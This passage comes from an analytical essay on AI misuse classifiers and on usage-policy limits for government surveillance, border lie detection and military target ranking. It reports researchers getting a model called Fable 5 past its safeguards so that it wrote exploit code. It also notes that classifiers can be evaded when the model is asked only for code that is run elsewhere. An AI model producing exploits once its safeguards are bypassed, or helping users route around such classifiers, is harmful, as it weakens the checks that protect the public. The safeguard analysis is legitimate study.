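Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of this approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including one with 32 worked examples. All three stopped fewer attacks than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run. Newer models probably apply written rules better, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed since 2025. But using a large model to check every prompt is still expensive.

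*LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* (Pospisil, 2026) points out that a model's "yes" or "no" doesn't give a reliable probability, and that asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. The model also has no information about whether forbidden prompts make up half of the traffic or one prompt in 100,000. Pospisil recommends using the model's answer as one input to a simple statistical model. For a prohibited-use list, the other inputs could include the account's age and its earlier flags.

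Models can misjudge an answer even when they have detailed written criteria. In the 2025 tests, a language model graded each answer against a checklist of harmful details. Attackers often earned high scores by getting long answers with a lot of loosely related information, or by rewording the question until it was nearly innocent. The grader had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that this grading was probably the weakest part of the system, so the attacks may have been less successful than their scores suggest.

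Intent needs a separate test because a model that reacts to alarming words may do well on obviously malicious prompts and still miss a change of purpose. OpenSafeIntent uses matched prompts to isolate that change. They measure how a model responds to a stated or implied intention, but can't show whether it would notice that the intention was false.

Informed people also disagree about borderline cases. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic considered the behavior a borderline case of routine defensive work, since weaker models could find the same flaws, but the government evidently took it more seriously.

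Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also produced more false positives during ordinary programming. The controls ended on June 30. The company has since proposed a common scale for rating such bypasses, because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious one was.

Disagreement among reviewers limits how accurate a classifier can be. If two experts label the same 1,000 borderline prompts and disagree on 150 of them, a classifier that matches the first expert perfectly will still be wrong 15% of the time according to the second. More training wouldn't help, because the experts disagree about what the rule means. Somebody has to decide that and add the answer to the constitution, preferably with an example. Both of Anthropic's studies used language models to grade the answers, so their results don't measure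 how often human experts would disagree.

### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Dario Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to ensure that safety measures keep pace with development.

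The pause is consistent with the good results from January. Those came from a system that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much less capable model, and attackers tested it only with requests about weapons of mass destruction. The harm from a missed request depends on what the model can do. If a new model can give an attacker ten times as much help, a classifier that misses the same share of requests lets through ten times as much harm.

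Anthropic had made a different choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with an unusually large safety margin and accepted that many harmless requests would fail. It still runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and says it is working to reduce false positives. A wide margin lets most customers use a new model sooner, but it mainly burdens biologists and security researchers. A pause affects all customers, as well as Anthropic, which loses sales. Amodei's statement doesn't give a target for the classifiers' accuracy, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has met its own standard when it resumes releases.

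## Three borderline uses tested against each list

A Pentagon agency that uses AI to profile citizens could break one company's contract and comply with another's, even if its analysts, data and software stayed the same. The result often depends on a single word. Here are three uses that come close to something at least one list forbids:

1. A Pentagon intelligence agency buys location and browsing data and has AI build profiles of citizens.
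2. A border agency uses AI to read travelers' faces for signs of deception.
3. An army unit uses software that ranks targets, and an officer approves each one within seconds.

The table gives the result under each list, with the deciding word in quotation marks. The results for the EU's list would apply to a European agency doing the same thing, and those for the companies' public policies would apply to an ordinary customer with no special agreement.

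| List | Profiles from bought data | Reading faces for deception | Ranking targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework of 2024 (repealed) | Allowed if there is a second reason: "solely" | Disputed: "justified" | Allowed, unless it makes "casualty" estimates without testing and oversight |
| NSPM-11 | Disputed: "unlawful" | Probably allowed: "unlawful" | Doesn't apply (no entry on weapons) |
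| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Doesn't apply to national security: "exclusively" | Allowed: "workplace" | Doesn't apply to the military: "exclusively" |
| Directive 3000.09 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Allowed without senior review: "selected" |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Banned: "consent" | Disputed: "safety" | Banned: "targeting" |
| OpenAI's usage policy | Banned: "authorization" | Allowed with "human review" | Banned unless OpenAI makes an exception: "use" |
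| Google's usage policy | Banned: "consent" | Disputed: "monitors" | Disputed: "violence" |
| Meta's Llama 4 policy | Disputed: "right" | Disputed: "sensitive" | Banned unless Meta makes an exception: "military" |
| Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon (no longer in use) | Banned: "mass" | Doesn't apply | Probably allowed: "autonomous" |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Probably banned: "commercially acquired" | Doesn't apply | Allowed: "independently" |
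| Google's Pentagon contract | Disputed: "appropriate" | Doesn't apply | Probably allowed: "appropriate" |

### Profiles built from bought data

Phone apps can pass a user's location to data brokers, either through code that a broker pays the developer to include or through automated auctions for advertising space. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* lists the border and immigration agencies among the government's buyers. According to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026), FBI director Kash Patel confirmed in early 2026 that the bureau also buys Americans' location data.

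The government generally needs a warrant to force a phone company to hand over similar records. The Supreme Court established this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records without showing probable cause. Under the "third-party doctrine" of the 1970s, people generally lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a company, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply that doctrine to phone location records because they reveal so much and nearly everyone has to carry a phone.

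*Carpenter* left open whether obtaining location data for a shorter period was also a search. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that it is a search under the Fourth Amendment, however short the period. Police investigating another robbery had used a warrant to get location data from Google on phones near a credit union, including about two hours of data on Okello Chatrie. The vote was 6–3, and the dissenters thought the third-party doctrine should apply because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's tracking feature, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

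In both cases the government had compelled a company to provide the data. Resch found no court that had directly decided whether the government also needs a warrant when it buys such data.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in 2021 that it didn't need a warrant to buy location data. Its position has some support, since brokers sell the records voluntarily and a private company or foreign government could buy them too. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) argues that the purchases nevertheless violate *Carpenter*. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) says it makes little sense for constitutional protection to depend on whether the government paid.

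*Chatrie* makes the government's position on location data harder to defend, since people no longer lose their rights just because an app company holds their records. But it doesn't settle whether a willing seller makes a difference. The law on browsing data is even less certain, because neither case involved it. Laperruque and Ringrose also point out that agencies buy data secretly, so the people affected rarely learn enough to sue.

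#### What the intelligence agencies' own advisers found

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of advisers to examine these purchases. The panel's report, ODNI (2022), released in June 2023, explains that the agencies treat data anyone can buy as "publicly available", like a newspaper, and therefore regulate it less strictly than other intelligence.

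Under the CIA's rules, staff should prefer the least intrusive way of collecting information, and publicly available information falls in the least intrusive category. An analyst may therefore have a reason to buy records on a million people instead of seeking records on one. The panel warned that buying a large dataset could invade privacy more than a narrow, targeted search. An agency could, for example, use bought data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

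The panel's first recommendation was that the agencies find out what they were buying, because earlier attempts to catalog the purchases had failed. ODNI followed with a common framework in May 2024 and acknowledged in the accompanying statement that data that seems harmless by itself can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine it and analyze it with sophisticated tools (ODNI, 2024). In September 2026 it published its first statistics on the purchases. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

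#### The bills of 2026

Congress could settle the legal question without waiting for a court, but it has not enacted either of two bills on the subject. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would prohibit federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* also supports the SAFE Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee that deals with the same problem.

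Supporters hoped to attach these reforms to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress couldn't agree on a renewal, and the law lapsed on June 12. Collection can still continue until about March 2027 because a court had already approved it for a year.

The government wants Congress to restore Section 702. As of November 18, it was unclear whether the annual defense bill would do so, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticizes Democrats who support using the bill to restore it, because their party's new majority would probably reform the program.

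#### Why "lawful" and "mass" give different answers

The word "lawful" makes the result depend on how the agency obtained and used the data, while "mass" makes it depend on how many people the agency watches. Suppose the agency buys the records of two million Americans and has AI write a profile of each person. A ban on mass surveillance covers this, but a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't if the agency's lawyers take the view the DIA took in 2021.

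If the agency instead profiles one journalist because of her articles, the results are reversed. A list that bans only mass surveillance would allow the profile, since she is only one person. A list that bans unlawful surveillance would probably forbid it, since the profile may well violate the First Amendment or the Privacy Act.

A court could also change what "lawful" means without anyone editing the contract. If the Supreme Court extended *Chatrie* to purchases next year, location profiles that agencies had considered lawful could become illegal. Such a ruling wouldn't change the meaning of "mass", which is already vague.

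The DIA's practice shows how vague it can be. In 2021 the agency told Congress that it received phone location data from around the world, through another agency that bought it, and kept the American records in a separate database. Staff needed approval from the agency's lawyers, its oversight office and senior leaders to search those records, and had received it five times in two and a half years. The agency held data on a mass scale but looked at little of it, so either side in a dispute could make a reasonable case. If AI wrote a profile of everyone in the database, the agency could no longer argue that it had looked at little of the data, because the software would have examined all the records.

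#### Who would notice

The agency's general counsel would normally decide whether the project was lawful, and could see the purchase agreement, the stated mission and the approvals for searches. An inspector general could also check the search logs. The AI company would usually see only prompts, and perhaps not even those on a classified network.

OpenAI's clause on commercially acquired data would give the company the best grounds for a complaint, but somebody would have to tell it where the data came from. A classifier might detect a table of thousands of phone advertising IDs and a request to describe each owner's habits. It would be much less likely to detect this use if the analyst asked the model only for code and ran it elsewhere. A contract could require the agency to record the source of every large dataset it gives the model and to let the inspector general check the records.

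### Reading travelers' faces for deception

From 2016 to 2019, the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested automated interviews at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Volunteers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analyzed their small facial movements for signs of lying.

In an early test with about 30 people, some of whom lied about the contents of a suitcase, the software was right roughly three-quarters of the time. A journalist for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as lies.

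Researchers at the University of Arizona developed an American equivalent called AVATAR, a kiosk that also analyzed travelers' voices. CNBC reported in 2018 that the kiosk detected deception 60% to 75% of the time, and sometimes up to 80%.

Supporters can reply that even mediocre software might do better than human officers, who are not good at detecting deception either. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the research and found that people detect deception from behavior about as well as chance, or slightly better. By then the Transportation Security Administration had spent about $900 million on a program that relied on officers to do this.

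But these tests don't show how well the software would work on real travelers. A volunteer who is told to lie has little to lose, while an honest asylum seeker may be terrified. Liars are also much rarer at a border than in a laboratory. Suppose 100 of 100,000 travelers lie about something important, and the software judges 75% of liars and 75% of honest travelers correctly. It would catch 75 liars and wrongly flag 24,975 honest travelers, so only about one in 334 flagged travelers would be lying.

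#### "Emotional state", "workplace" and "safety"

A vendor could argue that the American ban of 2024 didn't cover the software because deception isn't an "emotional state". That argument is weak if the software looks for fear or stress and treats them as evidence of lying, because it is then inferring an emotion first. The exception for a "justified" reason would have given the border agency a better defense, although it is hard to justify a tool that is wrong about a quarter of honest people.

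A lie detector fits the EU's ban more easily, because that ban also covers intentions, but travelers aren't at work. A European border agency could therefore use the software on passengers, but couldn't use it to find out which of its own guards take bribes. The AI Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for border control as high-risk, so legislators considered them and chose to regulate rather than ban them. A different ban might apply if the software predicted from personality traits alone that a traveler would commit a crime, but a lie detector judges whether an answer is true.

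Under Anthropic's policy, the agency would have to rely on the safety exception. If Anthropic interpreted "safety" as the European Commission does, looking for a bomber might qualify, but checking whether someone had lied about their job to get a visa wouldn't.

#### Errors the agency can't see

In the United States, the border agency would decide whether to use such a system, unless a court or Congress intervened. It would have the vendor's test results and its own records, but these would be misleading. Officers question the travelers the software flags and let most of the others through, so the agency learns about some false alarms but seldom about the liars it missed. It could get better evidence by also questioning a random sample of travelers the software had cleared, without telling officers who had been flagged.

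Outsiders would have less information. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for access to iBorderCtrl's documents and won access to only some of them. In 2023 the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal for further access.

A classifier could recognize this use more easily than the other two, because the user has to supply a face and ask whether the person is lying. But an agency would probably buy a specialized product, like iBorderCtrl, that doesn't use a general-purpose model. In that case, neither Anthropic's usage policy nor its classifiers would apply, and the best place for a safeguard would be the purchase contract. It could, for example, require the vendor to pass an independent test on real travelers before any officer relies on the scores.

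### Ranking targets for an officer to approve

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, and points out possible targets to military staff. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. CSIS describes it as software already in use, built for intelligence and targeting.

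Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. According to the same report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. The software has probably improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today, but they show that officers could approve targets quickly while the software was still less accurate than soldiers.

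A quick approval can still be careful. Analysts may have watched a missile launcher for days, and lawyers may have reviewed the strike before it reaches the officer. CSIS also argues that people can't process as much data, or make decisions as quickly, as future warfare will require. An officer who took ten minutes over every target might let a launcher escape and fire on a city.

#### How people respond to machine advice

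The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a recommendation because a machine made it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested this in 2024 with a simulated drone strike. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether to fire at a target, and then heard a robot's opinion before making a final choice. The robot's advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong. They still changed their minds most of the time when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

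Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, studied the same problem with Lauren Kahn in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. So a short introductory course could make officers trust AI too much, while thorough training might help.

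Neither experiment tested experienced targeting officers, who know more about weapons and have more at stake than volunteers. But officers work under pressures the volunteers didn't face, such as fatigue and a commander who wants results. The experiments are good evidence that human approval can fail as a safeguard, though they can't show how often it fails in Maven.

#### Approval as a formality

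Most of the lists that allow this use do so because an officer approves each target. That approval means the officer has "selected" the target under Directive 3000.09, and the model isn't acting "independently" under OpenAI's contract. Both would still be true if the officer accepted every recommendation after two seconds.

The word "appropriate" in Google's contract could give critics a stronger argument, since two seconds is hardly appropriate oversight for a strike near a school. But Google gave up any right to veto the Pentagon's operational decisions, so the Pentagon would probably decide what is appropriate.

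The 2024 framework had stricter wording for software that also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It required trained staff to oversee the estimate with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer who spent two seconds on both the target and the estimate would have struggled to meet that standard.

#### Evidence in the approval logs

The unit's commander and the officials running the program would normally decide whether the approvals were good enough. They would have better evidence than the decision-makers in the other two cases, because the software can record how long an officer looked at each target, which images they opened and how often they rejected a target.

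The rejection rate is more informative than the review time. Suppose officers rejected only ten of 1,000 recommended targets, and later checks show that 100 were wrong. The officers approved at least 90 wrong targets. The Pentagon could also test officers by adding false targets to the list in exercises. If officers approved most of them, their approval would be close to a formality.

A classifier could detect that a model was ranking targets, which would be enough to enforce Anthropic's public ban on targeting software. It couldn't detect whether the officer had thought about each target, because that happens after the model has answered. To address this, a contract could require the unit to keep approval logs, test officers with false targets, and send the results to the Pentagon's inspector general. The AI company wouldn't need to see classified targets, and no one would have to call the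 company during an operation.
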